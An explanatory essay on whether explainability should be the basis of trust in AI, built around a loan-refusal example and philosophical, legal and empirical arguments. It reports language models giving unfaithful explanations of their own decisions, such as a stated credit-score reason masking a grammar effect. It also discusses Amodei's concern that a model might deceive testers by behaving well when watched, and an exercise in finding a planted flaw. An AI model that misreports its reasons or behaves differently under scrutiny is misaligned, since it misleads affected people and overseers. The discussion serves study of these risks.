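# Explainability as a Foundation for Trust in Advanced AI, Given the Limits of Human Self-Explanation

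## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI system is explainable when someone can account for its decisions in terms that people understand. Regulators and researchers often treat explainability as a foundation for trust in AI, especially for decisions that affect someone's money or liberty. Critics reply that people cannot fully explain their own decisions either, yet they trust one another anyway. The dispute is partly about what "explanation" and "trust" mean and partly about facts, namely how well people know their own reasons and whether anyone can find out how a large AI system reached a decision.

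### One application, two decision-makers

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to act as loan officers and assess 2,500 generated applications. One fictional applicant, Li Wei, is a dental hygienist who earns $55,816 a year and wants to borrow $3,064 for unexpected legal expenses. Her credit score is low, at 584, but debts take up only 13.3 per cent of her income. Google's Gemma 3 12B received two versions of her application with the same finances, one in flawless English and one with frequent grammatical errors. It approved the first and refused the second. According to the reasoning text that came with the refusal, her credit score was "simply too low to approve the loan".

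A single flip like this proves little, because the researchers ran the models with some randomness, so the same application can get different decisions on two runs. The totals across 2,191 pairs of applications are better evidence. Gemma approved 3.5 percentage points more of the well-written applications (the margin of error runs from about 1 to 6 points), but the quality of the English appeared as a reason in only 1 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped.

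Suppose instead that a human loan officer refuses the application on an overcast afternoon and sincerely tells Li Wei that her credit score was too low. *Clouded Judgment* (Cortés, Duchin and Sosyura, 2016) examined credit decisions in more than 2,000 US counties from 1998 to 2010. Approval rates were 0.52 percentage points above the average for the same county and month on perfectly sunny days, and 1.13 points below it on overcast ones. Interest rates, which computers largely set, did not change with the weather, so a hidden difference between the borrowers is an unlikely cause. The time of day may matter too. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) analysed 26,501 requests to renegotiate loans at one large bank. After allowing for the risk factors on file, it estimated that a typical request had a 36 per cent chance of approval before 11 a.m. and about 4 percentage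 points less between 1 and 2 p.m.

All these effects are small. Most refusals would have been the same whatever the weather or the grammar, and the credit score may well have been the main reason for most of them. But nobody can tell from the stated reason which refusals were the exceptions, and even the officer who made a particular decision may, in hindsight, be no better able to tell than anyone else.

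### The argument in five steps

From cases of this kind some writers reach a conclusion about AI, by way of five steps:

1. People cannot fully explain their decisions, and they often confabulate, which means that they sincerely give a false account of their own reasons without knowing that it is false.
2. Nobody can fully explain the decisions of an advanced AI system either.
3. People trust one another all the same.
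4. Explanation therefore cannot be the foundation of trust in AI, and a demand for it will produce systems that merely imitate explanation.
5. Trust in AI must rest on something else.

Jean-Luc Mommaerts stated this argument plainly in two Aurelis blog posts of 18 August 2025, *Trustworthy A.I* and *The Illusion of Explainability*. He calls full explainability an illusion for humans and machines alike, thinks it unrealistic to expect more from AI than from ourselves, and warns that demanding it pushes developers towards shallow systems. He proposes alignment with compassion instead. The posts are useful because they set out the whole argument in one place, but they are not evidence for its steps.

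Steps one and two are factual claims, and experiments bear on both. With step three, they form the equal-opacity argument that people are as hard to see into as AI systems, that others trust them anyway, and that AI should therefore not face a stricter demand for explanation. Step three is less secure than it looks, because the fact that people trust one another does not show that their trust is justified or that it forms without explanations. Warwick Business School's *How can you trust AI* attributes our trust in people to their ability to justify themselves and respond to criticism, even though we understand nothing about their neurons. If that is correct, Li Wei's trust in the officer depends on the officer's reasons but not on a complete causal history of the refusal.

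The argument also drops a qualifier between steps two and four. The early steps deny that anyone can give a *full* explanation, while step four concerns explanation in general. An explanation can be accurate without being full. In the United States, for example, a lender that refuses credit must state the "principal reasons", and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the impossibility of a full explanation does not excuse a lender from following the rule.

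### What the terms mean

An explanation is an account of why a decision came out as it did. A full explanation would give every factor and step that produced the decision, which in the officer's case might include the clouds. A decision-maker is opaque when nobody knows how it actually makes decisions. The officer and Gemma are both opaque. Nobody has a raw record of the calculations in the officer's brain. By contrast, Google publishes Gemma's internal numbers, so an engineer can record every calculation behind a refusal but cannot say what those calculations mean. The explainable-AI researcher Wojciech Samek writes in *Artificial intelligence* that the functions of individual neurons, the small computing units of such systems, remain largely unclear.

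A post hoc explanation is one that the decision-maker or a second method produces after the decision. The officer's remark to Li Wei is post hoc. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reproduces another example, a refusal letter that the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to explain a different model's prediction. That model had put the applicant's risk at 70 per cent, above the limit of 25. In the letter, Claude gave the length of the loan as the strongest factor, 48 months against an average of about 18 among approved applicants, and advised asking for a shorter one. Claude only turned information about the prediction into prose, so the letter can be no more accurate than that information.

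An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the decision, and plausible if it convinces the person who hears it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. The judge can't detect the problem by inspecting the explanation, because that would require already understanding the model, and then the explanation would be unnecessary. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies and so will be inaccurate somewhere, and the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for its use.

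What counts as faithful can depend on how an explanation will be used. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for refusal notices that splits the joint effect evenly, 2 points to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points. If the lender's figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. The method correctly identifies the factors with the largest shares of the score, but the applicant would rather know which correction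 would lower it most.

Philosophers also distinguish normative reasons, which would justify a decision, from motivating reasons, which moved the person who made it. *Reasons for Action* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, a motivating reason that does not justify the policy. A credit score of 584 is likewise a respectable normative reason for refusing Li Wei, but it may not have been the motivating reason. An explanation can give a sound justification and still get the motive wrong.

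The weather does not fit neatly into this scheme. The officer never weighed the clouds when deciding, so many philosophers would say that they help to explain the refusal but were not anyone's reason for it. For a comparison with machines, it is simpler to count whatever in fact influenced the decision as motivating, because it is unclear whether Gemma weighs considerations at all.

In this debate, to trust something is to be willing to depend on it, and something is trustworthy if it deserves that dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property, and either can exist without the other. Many philosophers think trust also requires the possibility of betrayal. A friend can betray us, but a broken alarm clock can only disappoint us, so on this view we can trust the friend but not the clock. The debate over explainability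 does not need this stricter definition, as long as depending on the system carries some risk.

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, sharpen that notion in two ways. They hold that trust is always trust that a system will do some particular thing, which they call a contract. Li Wei might trust a lender's model to ignore her sex but not to judge her finances well. They also hold that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. An applicant who trusts the lender because its app looks polished has unwarranted trust, even if the model behind the app is excellent. This suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, make the system worse, and measure trust again. If trust does not fall, it did not depend on the system's quality.

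They describe two sources of warranted trust. One is the system's reasoning, when a person can follow it and it matches their idea of good reasoning, as with a doctor who cites respected studies. The other is the system's behaviour, as with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. Explanations matter chiefly to someone who judges by reasoning, since someone who judges by behaviour needs trustworthy tests instead.

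### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that continues text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Dozens of layers of arithmetic then combine each token's numbers with those of the tokens before it. The arithmetic depends on adjustable values called weights, about 12 billion of them in Gemma 3 12B. An automatic training procedure, not a programmer, set these values by adjusting them over an enormous amount of text until the model predicted the next token well. Further training then moved its answers closer to those its developers preferred. The result of the arithmetic is a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. It produces "approve" and "reject" in the same way as any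 other word, and no line of code fixes how much a credit score of 584 should matter.

Developers and researchers offer three things as explanations of a model's output. The most familiar is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Gemma's remark about Li Wei's credit score was part of one. Because each new token depends on the text so far, a chain of thought can shape the decision that follows it, and on a hard enough problem the model may be unable to reach the answer without it. But it may omit things that influenced the decision. The grammatical errors were still in the input when Gemma produced its verdict, and they could have affected the verdict directly or by biasing the reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore treat the chain of thought as another output to check rather than a record of the computation.

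A self-explanation is the reasons a model gives when asked about one of its decisions. It is new text, generated by the same process that produced the decision. To be reliable in its own right, it would need something like introspection, meaning knowledge of one's internal processes that an outside observer could not infer from behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a failure of this kind in a set of dilemmas about whether a car should swerve. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both explained a choice by citing a principle of inaction. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the people in the scenario and changed nothing else, both models chose to swerve, which the principle forbids. The paper presents this as a highly misleading case, but finds overall that self-explanations do help people predict what a model will do.

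The remaining candidate is a reading of the model's internals, in which researchers try to work out what patterns in the numbers stand for and whether those patterns drive the decision. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), researchers gave Gemma 3 12B loan applications with typically Black and typically white names and found no significant difference in approval rates. They nevertheless report a latent bias inside the model, which neither an approval rate nor a refusal letter would have revealed. But an applicant could do very little with this kind of explanation.

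### Three meanings of "foundation"

Step four of the argument is that explanation cannot be the foundation of trust. This is ambiguous because people use "foundation" for at least three different relations.

Explanation might be necessary for trust, in which case nobody should depend on a system that lacks it. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an article on the OECD's AI website, comes close to this position in claiming that AI cannot become a trusted technology in decision-making without sufficient explainability. The equal-opacity argument is directed at this claim, which a single case of warranted trust without explanation would refute. Critics offer the loan officer as such a case. Whether it succeeds largely depends on how much explanation the claim's defender requires. Requiring full explanation would disqualify both the officer and the machine, while requiring only accurate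 principal reasons might disqualify neither, or only whichever of them gets the reasons wrong.

A good explanation might instead be sufficient for trust, with no further support. Few people would defend this claim explicitly, but a lender acts on it when it expects a well-written letter to be enough to earn an applicant's trust. Plausible but unfaithful explanations count against the claim, and so do some faithful ones. If a lender truthfully told Li Wei that it had rejected her application because of her grammar, it would have explained the decision and given her a good reason for distrust.

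Explanation might instead be one support for trust among several, alongside test results, track records and a right of appeal. Nothing in steps one to three counts against this, since a partial explanation can still be worth having. Mommaerts would keep explanations for engineers who debug systems, auditors who check compliance and users who want some orientation, and describes their role as supporting.

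## The case that trust requires explanation

Many official statements make explanation a condition of trust without giving a reason. In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) collected several to dispute them. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote that explainability is necessary for determining whether an AI system is trustworthy, and an editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* called opening up algorithms to interpretation "a necessary first step".

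Philosophers have given better reasons for requiring explanation, based on what institutions owe the people they have power over. They write mostly about fairness and legitimacy, but their arguments bear on trust too. If an institution wrongs people by making decisions about them that it cannot explain, it does not deserve to have them depend on it, however willing they are. Others argue from the way people use AI advice, or from the worry that an advanced system might conceal what it would do.

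### What a decision-maker owes the person affected

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K., try him and execute him without ever telling him the charge. She gives a milder example from Washington, DC, which in 2009 introduced a model to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why.

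In Vredenburgh's view, both systems deny people informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to influence the rules, adjust their behaviour to them, and challenge decisions that misapply them. People's interest in self-advocacy is strongest when an institution has authority over them that they cannot reasonably avoid. Such institutions include courts, welfare offices, and private bodies that distribute goods too important to forgo, as credit often is.

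Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, for whom an interest justifies a right only if the interest is weighty and under threat, the right protects it better than the alternatives would, and the right is not so burdensome that someone could reasonably reject it. On the second condition, she argues that evidence of wrongdoing would not serve people as well as an explanation, using the case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder. In 2012 and 2013 he applied for a string of service jobs that used personality tests, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, used that evidence to file a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and they would need to know why the employer thinks the test matters before they could see anything to contest.

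Vredenburgh wants decision-makers to state the relevant rule and the main normative reasons for it. She also wants people to learn what generally brings about the outcome that the rule rewards, such as which financial habits make a borrower more likely to repay. These explanations have little to do with the inner workings of a model or a mind, and she thinks people usually don't need to know the motivating reasons behind a particular decision. Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, known as Robodebt, sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work because it assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly through the year. Once campaigners had publicised the method, recipients could correct mistakes without knowing how the system had handled their own files.

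A post hoc explanation would therefore be enough, provided that it is true. Vredenburgh calls false explanations useless or harmful, because people who act on them change the wrong thing or fail to hold anyone to account. But she allows an institution to explain a complex model with a simpler one, after checking that the two give matching results on new cases. This concedes more than it seems to, because the simpler model could match a lender's model on almost every application and still be wrong about the one where bad grammar was the deciding factor. Li Wei would then get a false explanation of her own refusal, even though the simpler model described the lender's general practice accurately.

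Vredenburgh's safeguards against this are collective. She would give people free experts, who see many cases and can notice patterns that no single applicant could, and she would require a justification whenever statistics suggest unfairness. Where an institution decides who receives serious harms or entitlements, she would forbid procedures so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply. Other philosophers reject the right itself. *No right to an explanation*, a direct reply to Vredenburgh, argues that no such right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation.

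### What the powerful owe the public

In Vredenburgh's account, the complaint belongs to the person who received the decision. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, thinks everyone else has one too. He focuses on power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. AI concentrates this power. For example, the head of a company that sells risk scores to courts can affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to prefer one definition of fairness to another.

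Lazar argues that good results are not normally enough to make power permissible. People with power must also follow public rules, treat like cases alike and answer to challenges, which he calls procedural legitimacy. They also need proper authority, which he thinks comes from the authorisation of the people they govern. Both conditions depend on publicity, meaning that the people governed can find out whether the conditions are met. He imagines a town that picks 1,000 litter constables by a secret random draw and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up litter you did not drop, and cannot prove he is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town has tried and failed to give its constables authority.

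A recent American policy raises the same problem. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* recounts that in March 2025 the State Department announced it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support of terrorist groups. Within a month and a half, 1,400 visas had reportedly been revoked. Officials gave the students no evidence, and in later explanations they mentioned only a criminal-records check. Citizens who approved of the policy were no better able than its opponents to judge whether officials were carrying it out as announced.

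Because the duty runs mainly to the political community, Lazar does not demand an explanation of every decision. It is enough that the powerful can give one on request, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen could use. They should be able to show:

- which rules the system applied, and what data it learned from
- whether the result changes when an irrelevant trait such as race changes
- whether a trivial change in the input would have reversed the decision
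- which people shaped the system, and who authorised them

A justification alone would not meet this demand, since someone with no right to decide can still reach a defensible decision. A post hoc explanation can meet it only if it draws on records and tests, because a persuasive rationale alone could not show that similar applicants were treated similarly.

This gives Lazar a reply to those who say that people only rationalise their decisions after the fact. He finds that view of human reason too gloomy, and he points out that an institution can describe its procedure, its evidence and its treatment of like cases without analysing anyone's private motives. A bank could do this for its refusal of Li Wei's application without knowing the officer's mood. The reply works against the claim that people cannot explain their decisions, but it is weaker against hidden influences such as the weather,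 which would not appear in the file and would show up only in a comparison of many similar applications.

Lazar tolerates opacity in medicine, because trials can measure whether a treatment works and because patients usually have good reason to trust doctors whose interests match their own. He thinks explanation matters most where these conditions fail, including in many of the public agencies and companies that use AI to exercise power. He recommends explanation there because people should not trust these bodies blindly, rather than as a way of making people trust them.

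Lazar's argument is also limited in how far it applies to private companies. It applies fully to governments and almost fully to companies that govern on the public's behalf, such as platforms that enforce copyright. But an ordinary lender only operates with the public's permission, and Lazar allows that the standards of procedural legitimacy may not apply to it. Li Wei's best claim against a private bank is therefore Vredenburgh's. Against a welfare agency, she could use Vredenburgh's argument, Lazar's, or the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's argument from public reason, which leads to a similar demand.

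### What European law requires

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, since a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, a credit score can itself count as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

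In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what counts as meaningful information about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not explain why her score was low. An expert for the Vienna court proposed giving her the data, the mathematical formula and her value on each factor, along with a list of scores from the six months before and after her own so that she could check whether the explanation was accurate.

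According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that people can understand which of their data it used, and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling, adds that even a detailed step-by-step description would be insufficient. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell people how much different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

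The GDPR thus requires a faithful and understandable explanation, but not a full one. A company may write it after the decision, but the words "actually applied" rule out one that is merely plausible. This is manageable for a traditional scoring formula, because somebody wrote its principles down. A lender that relied on a language model such as Gemma, whose principles nobody wrote down, would have to discover them by experiment, and presumably could not just pass on the reason the model generated.

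Pamuk has doubts about explanations of what would have changed a result, because people can act on them but can't use them to judge whether the requirements make sense. She imagines a child-protection algorithm whose explanation is that parents must move or get mental health treatment to get their child back. The parents would have little choice but to obey. Pamuk would prefer officials to justify the whole system in public, by standards that citizens have set politically and can dispute.

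The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions a person makes with a machine's help. Under Article 86, people who suffer a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system can ask the organisation that used it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act treats systems that evaluate creditworthiness as high-risk, as the leasing industry's association Leaseurope notes. If a loan officer in the EU refused Li Wei on Gemma's recommendation, the bank would therefore have to explain what part the recommendation played, but not how Gemma arrived at it.

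It is not entirely clear when this right takes effect. An amendment in 2026 moved the main rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so read literally it has applied since August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed. Someone who invoked Article 86 today could therefore expect a dispute over whether it applies yet, though that should end in December 2027.

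### Whether accurate advice improves decisions

Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that explanations are valuable even to people who would rather have a correct decision than an explained one. He agrees that results matter, but points out that in high-stakes settings a person usually decides whether to act on the system's output. An accurate system therefore improves results only if that person follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong.

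One study he relies on, by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Participants answered, saw advice from a system that was 86 per cent accurate, and could then change their answers. They earned extra pay for each correct answer. They scored 55.5 per cent without the advice and 53.9 per cent with it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time.

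Buijsman concludes that the advice made no difference because people did not follow it, but that cannot fully explain the result. If the 28 per cent of disagreements in which participants did switch had been a random selection, advice of that quality should have raised their scores by 8 or 9 points. Either they switched in the wrong cases or the system was less than 86 per cent accurate on the reviews they saw. In both cases, the accuracy figure was a poor guide to the final result, which is what Buijsman's argument requires.

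People can also rely on a system too much. Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate. They also spent less time on the task and clicked less, so they had apparently stopped checking. Experience helped recruiters with the weaker system and hurt those with the better one, because experienced recruiters were more inclined to think for themselves.

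A 2023 study found something similar with a language model. Management consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem that was beyond it gave answers 23 per cent worse than those of unaided colleagues. The drop was 29 per cent for consultants who had a short training session on how to use the model and 16 per cent for those who had none. Buijsman suspects that the trained consultants copied its output more readily.

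These results show that accuracy is not enough, but they do not show that explanation is the remedy. A recruiter who has stopped reading applications may not read explanations either. Buijsman concedes that the usual explanation methods bring little or no improvement, though he expects better ones to help. His case is stronger when it comes to correcting mistakes. An applicant who accepts every fact in her file may still dispute the reasoning, but she cannot do that without knowing what it was. Engineers face a similar difficulty. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, an error that was easy to diagnose from the outside, but subtler errors are not. Buijsman admits, however, that knowing the cause of an error does not always help, because often the only available repair is to retrain the system.

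Since nobody can yet properly explain the most capable AI systems, a strict requirement to explain them would ban them from every high-stakes use. Buijsman avoids this by requiring an explanation of the final decision rather than of the AI. He argues that the system should do a different job from the person who decides. For example, a system can help doctors diagnose sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, by suggesting possibilities to consider and tests to run. The doctor then bases the diagnosis on the test results and can explain it without mentioning the AI. At a health insurer, a system pays the claims it scores highly and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. Anyone whose claim is rejected can get the reasons from the employee who rejected it. Buijsman warns against systems that output the decision itself and leave a human to approve it.

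The sepsis design is convincing, but the insurer's has a gap, which would appear if Li Wei's bank copied it. Suppose that Gemma approves some applications and passes the rest to a loan officer. It approves the version of Li Wei's application in flawless English at once, but passes the version with mistakes to the officer, who sees a score of 584 and refuses the loan. The officer's explanation may be accurate, but it will not mention that Gemma would have approved the same person with better grammar. Explaining the officer's decision does not explain Gemma's decision to refer the application, so the bank would have to check that separately.

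### Inspecting a system that might deceive

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that people need to see inside advanced AI systems because a system's good behaviour may not reveal what it is disposed to do. He thinks such systems might develop a tendency to deceive people or seek power without anyone intending it, because training, rather than a programmer, shapes them.

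Developers test for these tendencies by observing what models do and say. Amodei objects that such tests are least reliable for detecting deceit, since a system that wanted to deceive its testers would try to behave well in front of them. He compares the method to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be somewhat informative, but nobody would rely on them. If he is right, a long record of good behaviour is weaker evidence about a system capable of deceit than about a pacemaker or a credit formula. The system's explanation of itself would not help either, because it is also behaviour that could be deceptive.

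He wants something like a brain scan that would identify dangerous tendencies from a model's internal workings before anyone depends on the model. He reports an early exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of tools for reading the model's internals. This result falls far short of a reliable scan, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one nobody expects.

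The scan would be useful only if it stayed independent of training. Ordinary training rewards a model for appearing to behave well, which it might learn to do without acquiring the right aims. Amodei therefore compares inspection to an exam whose questions the student has not seen. Developers would lose this check if they trained a model to produce reassuring scans, and he advises them to be very hesitant about doing so.

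Unlike the explanation Li Wei needs, this kind describes what a system is disposed to do across many situations, not why it made one decision. It is for engineers and perhaps regulators, so it need not be simple. But it must be faithful, because a plausible but false scan would lead people to trust systems they should fear.

Amodei argues that total ignorance of how AI models work becomes unacceptable once they are central to the economy and national security and can act largely on their own. He thinks partial progress is worth having, and he does not say that inspection is the only safeguard. He acknowledges that, when he wrote, there was no solid evidence of models deceiving people to gain power outside somewhat artificial experiments. A critic would have to show either that such aims are unlikely to arise in training or that developers can devise tests that a deceptive model could not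 see through.

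## The case that machines are held to a double standard

Some philosophers and AI researchers argue that demanding to see inside AI systems holds machines to a standard that people have never met. They note that the public accepts a few sentences of reasons from a judge or a loan officer, without examining what happened in their brains.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, said in 2018 that requiring AI systems to explain their decisions would be a disaster because people cannot explain their own decisions either. *Why I agree with Geoff Hinton*, an article on Data Science Central, added that most Western countries already have laws against discrimination. But a victim needs evidence to use those laws, as Kyle Behm's case showed.

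### The equal-opacity argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) give the fullest version of the argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They think people should have a legal right to an explanation, but they disagree with other supporters of that right about what the explanation should contain.

One of their targets is a 2018 report by a committee of the British House of Lords. The committee thought it unacceptable to use any AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. It accepted that this might delay the use of deep neural networks, which include language models. It wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in law, medicine and finance, "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy".

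Zerilli and colleagues reply that the people who now make these decisions could not pass the same test. A judge can list the factors behind a sentence and say how much weight each one had, but she cannot say how her brain arrived at the weights. She may also settle on the result she thinks is fair and then search for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest, because the trial judge saw the witness and they did not. In lending, a well-groomed applicant may win over a loan officer in the first few seconds.

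Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People cannot reveal the processes that produced their decisions. They offer reasons instead, and those reasons are often wrong.
2. AI systems can offer explanations of the same kind that are no less accurate.
3. Such reasons are good enough when people give them, even in court.
4. How much explanation a decision needs depends on what is at stake, not on who or what makes it.
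5. AI systems therefore need not explain themselves more fully than people do.

Steps 1 and 2 make up the claim that people and machines are equally opaque. Even if that is true, the conclusion also depends on steps 3 and 4, which are claims about what people owe one another and what they may demand of machines.

To defend step 3, Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", the practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires rather than by physics or by the way a thing's parts work together. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, her friends need to know only that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. A catalogue of her brain states, even an accurate one, would be of no use to them. When people ask why someone did something, they usually want to know why she did that rather than something else, and they want only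 the main factors. Zerilli and colleagues think the same is true of official decisions, because a judge or a welfare officer also has to justify an action to other people.

They want AI systems to give explanations at a similar level. A car insurer, for example, could show a driver the factors behind her predicted risk, such as her age and the number of trips she takes at night, with plus and minus signs marking how strongly each one affected it. Or it could tell her that she would have qualified for the lowest price if no more than 10 per cent of her driving had been at night. The Court of Justice of the European Union later took a similar position in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

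The intentional stance has a drawback, however. Zerilli and colleagues distinguish a person's reasons from the unconscious causes that may lie behind them, and want explanations to give the reasons. Such an explanation would leave out the overcast sky that may have influenced the officer who refused Li Wei. An applicant who suspects a hidden influence is asking about causes, so the officer's reasons do not answer her question.

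Step 4 is more demanding than critics sometimes assume. For high-stakes decisions such as parole and medical screening, Zerilli and colleagues want regular independent reviews of performance, whether a person or a machine decides. They also reject two reasons for treating machines differently. One algorithm may affect millions of people, but so does a supreme court, and if wide reach raises the stakes, it should raise the standard for both. Nobody can punish an algorithm for its mistakes, but they argue that punishment exists to counter bad motives, which machines do not have. This overlooks the motives of a bank that profits from a carelessly built model. The threat of a fine will influence the bank only if somebody can find out what the model did.

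Equal standards could also mean stricter standards for people. If approval rates fall on overcast days, a bank might check its officers' decisions more carefully and then hold its AI system to the same standard. Hinton's remark doesn't account for this possibility. The argument supports leniency towards machines only if the current standards for people are good enough, and the weather study is some evidence that they are not.

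### Familiar and unfamiliar opacity

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill argues that equal opacity does not justify equal standards. He is willing to grant that AI systems can be as transparent as people, but objects that what remains hidden in AI systems is different from what remains hidden in people.

He starts from an extreme case, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that a powerful AI system might carry out its instructions disastrously, such as by turning the universe into paper clips. Nobody fully understands the human brain either, but nothing hidden in it would lead a person to do that. Human brains evolved slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden processes are much the same from person to person. You don't need a theory of the brain to know that someone will usually duck if you swing a bat at his eyes. AI systems change quickly, learn from very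 different data and have different goals, so experience with one may reveal little about the next.

Zerilli and colleagues argued that biased machines don't justify a special standard, because people are biased too and are often harder to correct. A passport system that rejected an Asian man's photograph because his eyes appeared closed needed more varied training photographs, whereas a person's racial prejudice may survive any amount of contrary evidence. Hill accepts that this is a powerful reply if machines merely repeat human prejudice, but he fears that they will also produce new forms of it and new ways to hide it.

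The prejudice in Li Wei's case, against people who write poor English, is familiar, so an auditor would think to test for it, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. But suppose a lender's model marked people down for some combination of their postcode, the hour they applied and the length of their employer's name. No auditor would think to look for that, though it might be easy to correct once found.

One answer to Hill is that human opacity is not very safe. People have started wars for reasons they concealed or did not understand, and Zerilli and colleagues say that an official who can send an army into battle should face a high standard. Hill could reply that societies have had centuries to learn what such people are likely to do, and have built parliaments and courts partly to restrain them. Another answer is that familiarity can grow. A bank that kept the same model for ten years would come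 to know its behavior fairly well, though a bank that replaced its model every year would have to start learning again each time. Hill more or less accepts this, since he allows that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of AI, it changed slowly and people had watched it for a long time.

Zerilli and colleagues' best reply is to build the objection into their own view. Failures that are hard to predict make a decision riskier, so the standard should rise because the stakes are higher, not because the decision-maker is a machine. This reply preserves step 4 but gives up the conclusion, since today's AI systems will face a stricter standard in practice if they are less predictable than people.

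Hill's argument still supports more scrutiny of AI, but it is a weaker case for more explanation. He warns that an AI system's plausible reasons could disguise the processes that ought to alarm people, so a rule that only required reasons could do harm. Extensive testing would address his worry, as would the kind of inspection Amodei wants, if it worked.

### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

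Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that the usual comparison covers only whether a stated reason matches the process that produced a decision, and leaves out how giving the reason affects later behaviour. If a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, her colleagues will expect her to apply the same test to others and will criticise her if she does not. She knows this, so she tends to keep to what she said. Even if experience had little to do with the original decision, it will probably influence her later ones.

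When a person attributes a belief or a reason to herself, she partly makes it true. Philosophers call this mindshaping. Peters finds support for it even in experiments that seem to show how little people know about their own choices. After researchers tricked participants into defending a political view they had not expressed, many still held the view a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

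Peters contrasts this with a common arrangement in which one program makes a decision and another explains it. One well-known tool, LIME, makes small changes to an input, observes how the decision changes, and builds a simple model that imitates the original for similar inputs. He imagines such a tool explaining a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend. The tool cites the prisoner's age when the system actually used his ethnicity, because the two happen to correlate in the records. The tool has no influence on the system it describes, so its explanation will be wrong in the same way next time unless a programmer notices. A parole officer who cited age, however, would be under some pressure to start using it.

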